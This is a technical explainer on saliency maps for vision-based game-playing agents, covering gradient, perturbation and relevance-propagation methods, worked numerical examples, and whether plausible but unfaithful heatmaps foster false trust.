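# Saliency maps for vision-based agents: how they work, what they miss, and whether they create false trust

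## What is a saliency map, and what does it say about an agent?

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image. It scores each pixel or region by its influence on a model's output, with brighter colours for higher scores. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. They now also make them for vision-based agents, such as game players, robots and driving systems, which repeatedly receive images and choose actions. People use the maps to work out why an agent acted as it did, but some researchers warn that the maps can also make people more confident in an agent than its behaviour justifies.

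Much of the work on agents uses old Atari video games such as Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall near the top. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows a frame from a trained agent's game in which the heatmap is bright over a gap in the wall. Such a gap, or tunnel, is valuable because a ball that gets through it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and clears many bricks quickly. A viewer who knows this might conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested that conclusion by moving the tunnel and drawing the map again.

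### What the agent computes

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the loop in which an agent plays Atari games. At each time step, the agent picks a legal action, such as moving the paddle left. The emulator, the program that runs the game, updates the ball and the bricks, then returns an image of the new screen and a reward, which is the change in the score. The agent receives only the pixels and has no access to the emulator's record of where the ball is. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames stacked together. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that its actions lead to more reward over time, though the reward for an action may arrive thousands of steps later.

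A network of this kind can produce several outputs from the same frame, and a saliency map always concerns a particular one. The policy is the agent's rule for turning observations into an action or into probabilities over actions. The network usually computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The value estimate is the agent's prediction of the total future reward from the current state. A Q-value is its prediction of the total future reward if it takes a given action now.

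Suppose the ball is dropping into the left corner while the paddle is at the far right. The agent is about to lose the ball whatever it does, so an accurate value estimate is low, and so are the Q-values for all the actions. If the ball is instead falling just to the left of the paddle, the value estimate can be high while the Q-values differ sharply, because moving right would lose the ball.

The agents that Mnih and colleagues trained output one Q-value per action and usually take the action with the highest value. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose network outputs both a policy and a value estimate. It draws two maps over each frame, blue for the policy and red for the value estimate. If the tunnel is bright in the value map, it affects how much reward the agent predicts, but it may not affect where the paddle goes next.

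### Where the maps come from

Feature attribution divides responsibility for one output among the parts of the input. For an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and a saliency map displays the result.

Saliency maps were used on image classifiers before they were used on agents. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for one label. In the same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and recorded how the classifier's output changed, to find out whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied Simonyan and colleagues' method to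 an agent that played the driving game Enduro, and Greydanus and colleagues later replaced the grey square with a small local blur. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) still uses the older method, applying it to the policy and the value estimate of agents playing Starpilot, a game full of small, fast projectiles.

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it for a model that is already trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists policies written as decision trees, rules, equations or programs, in which a person can follow the route from observation to action. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" only for this direct readability and "explainability" for post-hoc explanation.

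The distinction is less reliable than the two terms suggest. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention mechanisms in language models, which weight some parts of the input more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these mechanisms as a direct view of a model's reasons, but later work cast doubt on that. The warning also applies to game-playing agents, because some designers build attention mechanisms into them and display the weights as a heatmap.

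A saliency map is also a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one decision in one state, whereas a global explanation describes how the agent behaves across many states. A game of Breakout can run to thousands of frames, each with its own map, and someone watching a video of those maps still has to generalise from many local explanations. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to the common practice of picking a few frames from a trained agent and interpreting them by eye, which they consider prone to storytelling after the fact. They instead add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of frames. This gives one number per object, which researchers can compare between agents or training stages. This comes closer to a global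 description, though Beylier and colleagues accept that the numbers alone cannot establish that the policy uses the object.

### Pixels, representations and strategies

A viewer can draw three claims of increasing strength from the bright tunnel:

- these pixels changed the network's output;
- the agent represents this object, so that something inside the network stands for a tunnel as such;
- the agent pursues this strategy, and steers the ball towards tunnels.

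A saliency method measures only how much the pixels influence a chosen output. The software alters part of the image, or calculates the effect of a very small alteration, and records how much the output changes. It doesn't move the ball or the bricks in the emulator, and the usual procedure doesn't represent concepts such as a tunnel or an aim. Each result applies to only one frame, one output and one kind of alteration. For example, blurring the gap and painting it grey can produce different scores.

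The claim about representation needs more evidence because many concepts can correspond to the same pixels, as Atrey and colleagues point out. The bright patch in the Breakout frame marks a tunnel, which is also a particular location on the screen, a dark area with sharp edges, and a sign that the game has been going on for some time. A network that responded to any one of these could produce the same heatmap. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one while holding the others fixed, for example by moving the tunnel elsewhere in the wall.

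An agent's strategy is what it does over long stretches of play, including what it would do in situations the frame does not show. If the agent aims at tunnels, it should move the paddle differently when the tunnel is elsewhere, but a single heatmap cannot show whether it does. Testing the claim requires an intervention, which is a change to the game or scene itself, made to find out what causes the agent's behaviour. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers write out the whole chain of reasoning beforehand: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. Each step can be wrong separately. For example, an agent might well represent tunnels but use them only to predict its reward, without ever steering towards one.

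Saliency maps are usually described in terms of attention, which makes it easy to read too much into them. Wang and colleagues wrote that part of their network "pays attention" to the road, and *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* presents its maps as a view of where the network "directs its attention". A person who pays attention to a car has noticed the car, but high saliency on a car's pixels means only that the network's output is sensitive to those pixels. The network may have identified a car, or it may have detected much less.

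The claim about pixels can still be useful. If the displayed score strongly affects an agent's choice of action, its developer has found something surprising to investigate, but does not yet know what the agent uses the score for.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who judge a heatmap by eye tend to ask whether it makes sense. They are judging its plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was right.

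A saliency map can look wrong to a person and still be faithful to what the agent depends on. In Breakout, a human player would watch the ball and the paddle, so a map that is bright there looks sensible and one scattered over the empty background looks broken. But if the agent depends on something in the background, the scattered map is the faithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful, because someone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. They are equally wary of evidence that people perform better with an explanation than without one, and illustrate why with an invented system that labels text and displays a heatmap over the words. The heatmap marks random content words when the system's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon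 do better because they trust the answers that come with nicer-looking maps. The maps are useful but unfaithful, since the marked words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that a set of attribution scores does not come with one. One reader can take the scores as forecasts of how much the output would change if each part of the input changed. Another can take them only as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the most important region. Even that region could be either the one the output depends on or one that would be enough to produce the output without the rest. Erasing the ball from a Breakout frame could well change the agent's action, while a screen showing only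 the ball might not lead to the original action. A heatmap centred on the ball would then be accurate on the first reading of the region and inaccurate on the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that how people use the explanation has to determine which reading applies.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. This seems the fairer standard for saliency maps, and it allows that a map may be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another.

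### False trust

Researchers worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such explanations may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not. False trust is the broader term for confidence in a system, or in one's own understanding of it, that the system's behaviour does not justify.

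High trust is not a problem in itself, so a measure of false trust has to compare trust with some standard. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) compares how trustworthy a person believes a system is with how trustworthy it actually is, and calls it over-trust when the belief is higher. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses the older term "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Too little trust is also a problem, because people then miss out on good help.

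In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. They imagine a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The model may be excellent, but the user would have trusted a poor model with the same interface just as much. Heatmaps could work the same way. If they raise people's confidence in competent and incompetent agents equally, the added confidence is unwarranted in both cases.

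This suggests an experiment, described by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, in which the experimenter measures people's trust, makes the system actually better or worse, and measures their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, it didn't depend on the system's quality. Experimenters can measure reliance by counting how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong, or they can compare people's stated confidence in the system with its record. To test people's confidence in their own understanding, experimenters can ask them to predict the agent's next action and compare their accuracy with how sure they felt.

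A questionnaire is weaker evidence, because volunteers who watch clips of Breakout usually have nothing to lose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trust exists only when a person has something to lose, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

All these measures except the prediction of actions also require somebody to know when the system was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many real decisions nobody does. With an image classifier, the experimenter can usually look up the correct label. Agents are harder to judge, because a single move of the paddle often can't be called right or wrong on its own, and the score reflects a long series of moves. An experimenter can instead ask people which of two agents will score higher, and then let both agents play.

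## How is a score for each pixel computed?

Researchers can compute a pixel's score in several ways, and the score means something different in each. They can calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the pixel, or do a similar calculation on a layer deep inside the network. They can also divide the output among the pixels by passing it backward through the layers, or cover part of the image and run the network again to see how the output changes.

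A toy agent makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its input has three features: the ball, the paddle and the score display. Each has the value 1 if it is present in the frame and 0 if it is absent. The agent's score for moving left is:

score for "left" = 3 × ball + 1 × paddle + 0 × score display

When all three features are present, the score is 4. In the formulas below, f(x) is the chosen output when the network receives image x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

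### Gradients

The simplest method scores each pixel with a derivative:

score of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The derivative for pixel i is the rate at which the output changes as pixel i gets slightly brighter and all the other pixels stay the same. In the toy agent, raising the ball's value by 0.01 raises the score for "left" by 0.03, so the ball's derivative is 3. The paddle's is 1 and the score display's is 0.

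Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by starting from a weighted sum of pixel values, in which the weights show how much each pixel matters. Very close to any one image, a weighted sum also approximates the output of a deep network, and its weights are the derivatives of that output with respect to the pixel values. A large derivative therefore means that a small change to the pixel changes the output a lot. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest, ignoring sign, as the pixel's score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this method.

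Raw gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider two explanations in *SmoothGrad*. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives may fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that their values at any one image mean little. To look for such fluctuations, they gradually altered a photograph, in total by too little for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The classifier's label stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives changed considerably.

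*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient for the label "barbell" changed much faster from frame to frame than the classifier's score for that label. A gradient map that flickers during a game therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's decision is changing as quickly.

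SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the results:

score of pixel i = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies of x

With SmoothGrad, the score describes a neighbourhood of similar images instead of a single one. Smilkov and colleagues got good results from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. Their results therefore show that SmoothGrad makes maps more plausible, but not whether it makes them more faithful.

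Averaging over small amounts of noise may not help with another weakness of gradients, which is that the derivative can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A feature can have a derivative of zero even when the output depends on it. For example, a function's output might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, but removing the feature by setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. An agent could be in the same position when the ball has already made it almost certain to move left. Brightening the ball slightly cannot make the agent much more certain, so the ball gets a score near zero.

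Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix this. The user chooses a baseline, x′, which is an image meant to contain no information, such as a completely black one. The software then moves from the baseline to the real image in small, equal steps and records the gradient at each step:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from x′ to x

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so each score is a pixel's share of the difference between the outputs for this image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the computed scores add up to this difference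 and to use more steps if they don't.

Integrated gradients does not make the map easier to read. Samek and colleagues compared methods on image classifiers and found that it produced very fine maps, with many pixels counting for the label and many against it. They used the size of the compressed heatmap file as a rough measure of how much detail a viewer must take in. For one network, the files averaged about 5,800 bytes for integrated gradients and 700 bytes for occlusion, which scores whole patches.

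### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each location. In early layers the patterns are simple, such as edges and corners. In later layers of an image classifier, Zeiler and Fergus found feature maps that responded to dogs' faces and to whole keyboards.

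Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer, because its patterns are the most meaningful and the layers after it lose track of location. The software first computes the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages these derivatives over each map, which gives the map a single weight. It then adds up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

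αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all cells of feature map Aₖ

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. In a cell where their values are 3 and 1, the heatmap gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In a cell where their values are 0 and 4, the total is −4, so the heatmap gets 0. Each score is therefore the amount of net evidence for the chosen output at that location, and locations with net evidence against it all get 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because otherwise the map sometimes highlights objects that belong to other labels.

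The heatmap is coarse because its scores come from the last convolutional layer, which has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells in two widely used classifiers. When the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no detail. An object as small as the ball in Breakout may occupy only part of a cell, so a reader can't tell from a bright blob around the ball whether the ball or something next to it produced the score.

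Grad-CAM's maps are coarser than those of some other methods, but they better separate one output from another. Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a cat and a dog and drew a map for each label. With guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, the two maps were nearly identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal named by the label. A person who wants to know why an agent moved left and not right needs maps that differ between the two actions.

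However, using a single weight per feature map could cause problems for agents. A feature map that responds to the ball might raise the score for "left" when the ball is on the left of the screen and lower it when the ball is on the right. The derivatives could then cancel out when averaged over the whole grid, and the ball would hardly show up in the heatmap. This matters less in image classification, because a dog is usually evidence for "dog" wherever it is in the image.

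### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity to divide up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output and give it a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit, or neuron, then passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, and the process repeats until it reaches the pixels. The total has to stay the same at every layer:

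f(x) = sum of relevance in the last layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

This condition leaves open how a neuron divides its relevance. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues is to divide it in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron i has the activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron k has the weight wᵢₖ, then it contributed aᵢwᵢₖ, and:

relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum of the contributions of all inputs to k)

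The toy agent's output is 4. The ball contributed 3, the paddle 1 and the score display 0, and the rule returns exactly those amounts.

It also distinguishes evidence for an output, which gets a positive score, from evidence against it, which gets a negative score. If one input contributed 6 and another −2, the output is again 4, and the inputs get relevances of 6 and −2.

Bach and colleagues warn that keeping the total constant does not by itself make the scores meaningful. Suppose a different rule divided the relevance according to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. The inputs that contributed 6 and −2 would get 3 and 1. These still add up to 4, but the second input would appear to support an output that it lowered. Completeness in integrated gradients has the same limitation, because it constrains only the sum of the scores.

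The basic rule also fails when positive and negative contributions sum to zero, because it divides by that sum. Practitioners therefore use modified rules, often different ones for different layers. Samek and colleagues describe one that favours positive contributions, which suits the early layers. So two people can apply "layer-wise relevance propagation" to the same network and image and get different maps.

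Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They construct two small networks that give the same output for every input but have different internal wiring, and show that layer-wise relevance propagation scores their inputs differently. They consider this a defect because the scores depend on irrelevant details of how the network is built. The objection is convincing if the aim is to learn which pixels affect the output, since the answer must be the same for both networks, but less convincing if the aim is to trace how a particular network computes its output, since the two networks compute it differently.

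### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

A perturbation is a deliberate change to part of the input. Occlusion, the covering test that Zeiler and Fergus introduced, scores each patch by the fall in the output:

score of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

The score is positive if the output was higher with the patch visible and negative if it was lower.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". The top label remained "Pomeranian" for most other positions of the square.

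In the toy agent, covering the ball lowers the score for "left" from 4 to 1, so the ball gets 3. Covering the paddle lowers it from 4 to 3, so the paddle gets 1. Covering the score display changes nothing, so it gets 0. Occlusion and the gradient agree because the model is a plain sum. Each feature has the same effect per unit of change whether it changes a little or disappears, and that effect doesn't depend on the other features.

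Neither condition holds for most networks. In Sundararajan and colleagues' one-feature example, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, but covering the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, which gives the feature a score of 1. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the feature, while covering measures the effect of removing it. The methods can also disagree when the effect of the ball depends on where the paddle is.

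RISE covers many parts of the image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate thousands of random masks, run the network on each masked copy and give every pixel the average output of the copies in which it was visible:

score of pixel i = (1 / pN) × sum over all masks of f(masked image) × M(i)

Here N is the number of masks, p is the probability that a mask leaves a given pixel visible, and M(i) is 1 if the mask shows pixel i and 0 if it hides it. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a small grid, enlarge it with soft edges and shift it by a random amount. They do this because switching individual pixels on and off would need far too many masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can disturb a network in strange ways. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which tests explanations of classifiers that detect manufacturing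 defects, uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid.

Only the differences between pixels' RISE scores are informative, because a pixel that has no effect can still get a positive score. Suppose that masks hide each of the toy agent's features half the time. The average score for "left" is then 3.5 when the ball is visible (3 from the ball plus 0.5 from the paddle), 2.5 when the paddle is visible, and 2 when the score display is visible, even though the score display has no effect. Subtracting 2 from each score leaves 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which have the same proportions as the occlusion scores.

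LIME also hides several parts at once, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They grey out random combinations of superpixels and record the network's output for each copy. Then they look for the weighted sum g that best predicts those outputs:

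g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

choose the weights w to minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Each z is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original image, so these count for more. The weight w of a superpixel is its score, which estimates how much the output rises when that superpixel is visible. For the toy agent, g can match the real score exactly, and the weights are 3, 1 and 0.

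Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. Hiding individual superpixels can't reveal, for example, that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since the tint is everywhere. The network's output may also vary so irregularly across images similar to the original that no weighted sum predicts it well. They suggest measuring how well g fits the recorded outputs and showing users the result. LIME also can't score the ball separately if a superpixel merges it with part of the background.

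### Choices hidden in the map

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, each combine three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to examine, and how to turn the results into a score. They created more than 60 further methods by combining the options in new ways. A heatmap doesn't show which choices were made, so a reader has to find them in the accompanying text or code.

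A saliency map can change completely depending on which output it explains. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of sheep in which a classifier reported both sheep and a cow. The map for "cow" was bright on a black sheep, which the classifier had apparently mistaken for a cow. That map would not help explain why the classifier also reported sheep.

Even for a single label or action, a map of the raw score can differ from a map of the probability. Suppose that covering the score display lowers an agent's raw scores for all actions by 2. The display is then bright in a map of the raw score for "left" but dark in a map of the probability of "left", because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score when they generated artificial images to represent a label, because a label's probability can also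 rise when the scores of other labels fall.

The result also depends on what replaces a covered region. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) makes this point about integrated gradients, where each baseline makes its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. Black is the usual choice, but black pixels can also carry information. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if the software multiplies a gradient map by the pixel values and stores black as 0, a black ball on a white background always scores zero.

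Breakout has a black background, so a tunnel through the wall is a strip of black pixels. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for each of these pixels, so integrated gradients gives the tunnel a score of zero however strongly the network depends on it. Occlusion also gives a score of zero if a black patch covers only the tunnel, because the patch changes nothing. Medical images pose a similar difficulty, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) concludes that it is unclear which replacement values are neutral.

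Patch size affects what a score can show. If one patch covers both the ball and the paddle, the toy agent's score for "left" falls from 4 to 0, and the map gives the whole patch a 4 without showing that the ball accounts for most of it. A patch much smaller than an object may leave enough of the object visible for the network to recognise it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) gives its settings for models that answer questions about pictures in enough detail for another researcher to reproduce the maps: a black square 56 pixels wide, moved 28 pixels at a time, with the change measured in the logarithm of the probability of the model's chosen answer. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) tuned such settings for each method before comparing the methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

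Finally, software turns the scores into colours, usually after normalising them, which means rescaling them to a fixed range such as 0 to 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 then produce the same heatmap as scores of 0.03, 0.01 and 0. If the software normalises each frame separately, the brightest spot in one frame may have a hundred times the influence of the brightest spot in the next, and a viewer can't tell.

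Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, which can make the rest of the map almost completely black. They therefore gave the top 1% of pixels the same maximum value. For photographs, they got clearer maps by ignoring the sign of the gradient, because it is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a bright ball on a dark one. However, ignoring the sign makes evidence for a label look the same as evidence against it.

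### Images unlike any in training

Covering part of an image can add information as well as remove it, contrary to what perturbation methods assume. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is unlike the photographs the classifier was trained on, and the square itself may affect the output. Greydanus and colleagues point out that the square adds a new colour and new edges, and could make a classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a related case in which a classifier labels an oval piece of a picture on a plain background "balloon". In Breakout, a grey rectangle above the paddle might resemble a brick.

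*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) tested how serious this problem is for image classifiers. Masking a small part of an image, wherever it was, led convolutional networks to give the wrong label. The networks appeared to base the label on the pattern of the mask instead of the part of the image still visible. This distortion, which the paper calls missingness bias, could make LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. So when the output falls after a patch covers the ball, the cause may be the loss of the ball, the patch itself, or both.

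Researchers can measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each label for normal images and for masked ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes MCal, which corrects for the difference. However, matching the overall frequencies does not guarantee that the output for any particular masked image is sensible.

Another approach is to make the altered image look more natural. Greydanus and colleagues blur the image locally, which makes an agent less certain about where the ball is without adding a new object. But blurring may remove too little information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings and what remains visible. The region could then get a low score even though the classifier uses it.

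A more thorough solution is to replace the region with content that could plausibly have been there. A generative model can paint one replacement, or the software can average the output over many replacements. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over what is likely given the rest of the image is the only approach consistent with the rules of probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this requires first building a model of what is likely.

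In a game such as Breakout, a frame without a ball can look natural, but it normally occurs when the player has just lost the ball. The network may respond to the apparent loss, in which case the score would reflect more than the missing information about the ball's position.

Gradient methods make much smaller changes, but these are not realistic either. A derivative measures how the output changes when one pixel brightens alone, whereas a moving ball changes many pixels together. Greydanus and colleagues add that changing an image along the gradient tends to make it less realistic. Integrated gradients also runs the network on darkened copies of the image, which may look unlike anything in training.

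Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation do not alter the image, because they start from the network's activations for the original, but they need access to the inside of the network. Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work with any agent. Huber and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of perturbation methods. They also report a trend towards these methods in research on game-playing agents, which this advantage may help explain.

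## What changes when the network chooses actions?

Unlike an image classifier, a vision-based agent often stores information from earlier frames, and its actions affect what it sees next. The methods in the previous section can all run on agents, but users must decide which changes in the agent's outputs matter and how to handle information that isn't in the current frame.

### Blurring part of the frame

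To compute their policy and value maps, Greydanus and colleagues make a blurred copy of the current frame and mix it into the original around one point:

altered frame = (1 − M) × original frame + M × blurred copy

The mask M is highest at the chosen point and fades smoothly with distance. The software then runs the network on both frames and compares the logits, the raw scores for the actions:

policy score of the point = ½ × sum over all actions of (logit before − logit after)²

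The value map uses the value estimate instead:

value score of the point = ½ × (value before − value after)²

The software repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the frame.

The two maps can highlight the same object at different times. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the policy map highlighted one alien as the agent lined up its shot. The value map highlighted the same alien later, shortly before the hit earned a reward.

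Squaring removes the sign, so the policy map can't show whether blurring a region made the chosen action more or less likely. The sum also covers all actions, so a region can be bright because it affects an action the agent was never going to take.

### Masking whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Their software slides a small picture of each kind of object over the frame to find where it occurs, then paints over one object at a time in the background colour. The object's score is the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action:

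score of object = Q(action) with the object − Q(action) without it

Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if its score is positive and "bad" if negative. Removing a ghost, for example, might raise the Q-value, which would make the ghost a bad object.

The result is one signed number per object, which is easier to read than a gradient map of the same frame. However, someone has to supply pictures of the objects, and the map can't show anything they leave out. This is a risk in Ms. Pac-Man, where Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps suggested that some partly trained agents located Pac-Man by the look of the corridors it had already emptied, not by the character itself.

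The score also doesn't account for the other actions. A nearby ghost may lower the Q-values of all directions by the same amount. The map for "right" then marks the ghost as bad, even though the ghost gives the agent no reason to prefer one direction over another.

### Scoring only what affects the chosen action

Suppose an agent's Q-values are 5 for left and 4 for right, so it moves left. Covering region A lowers both values by 2. Covering region B lowers left to 4 and raises right to 5.

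| | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action | Blur score | Fall in Q(left) | Probability of left | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 5 | 4 | left | | | 0.731 | |
| Region A covered | 3 | 2 | left | 4 | 2 | 0.731 | 0 |
| Region B covered | 4 | 5 | right | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.63 |

If the Q-values serve as the logits, the blur method gives region A a score of ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4 and region B a score of ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. Iyer and colleagues' score also ranks A above B, even though only region B changes the action.

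Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid highlighting features that don't explain the chosen action. Their paper, *Explain Your Move*, gives the example of a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen makes all of White's moves worse by about the same amount. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. Puri and colleagues argue that neither piece explains the chosen move, although both the blur method and Iyer and colleagues' method can highlight pieces like these.

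SARFA first converts the Q-values into probabilities and measures how far the probability of the chosen action, â, falls:

P(â) = exp(Q(â)) / sum over all actions of exp(Q(a))

Δp = P(â) before − P(â) after

Removing White's queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so Δp is close to 0.

To deal with the pawn, SARFA sets the chosen action aside, converts the remaining Q-values into probabilities of their own, and measures how much these change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

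D = sum over the other actions of P′(a) × ln(P′(a) / P(a))

K = 1 / (1 + D)

Here P is the probability before the change and P′ the probability after it. K is 1 if the balance among the other actions stays the same, and approaches 0 as it shifts. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either of them is low:

score = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

For region A, Δp is 0 and so is the score. For region B, Δp is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Right is the only other action, so its probability among the remaining actions is 1 both before and after, which makes D 0 and K 1. The score is 2 × 0.462 / 1.462, or about 0.63.

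With a third action, the divergence can affect the score. Suppose the Q-values are left 5, right 4 and stay 4, and covering region C raises "stay" to 7 and changes nothing else. The probability of left falls from 0.576 to 0.114, so Δp is again 0.462. But "stay" now dominates the other actions, so D is about 0.50 and the score drops to 0.55. Whether this lower score is appropriate depends on the reader's question. Region C doesn't raise the Q-value for left, but it is the reason the agent didn't stay where it was.

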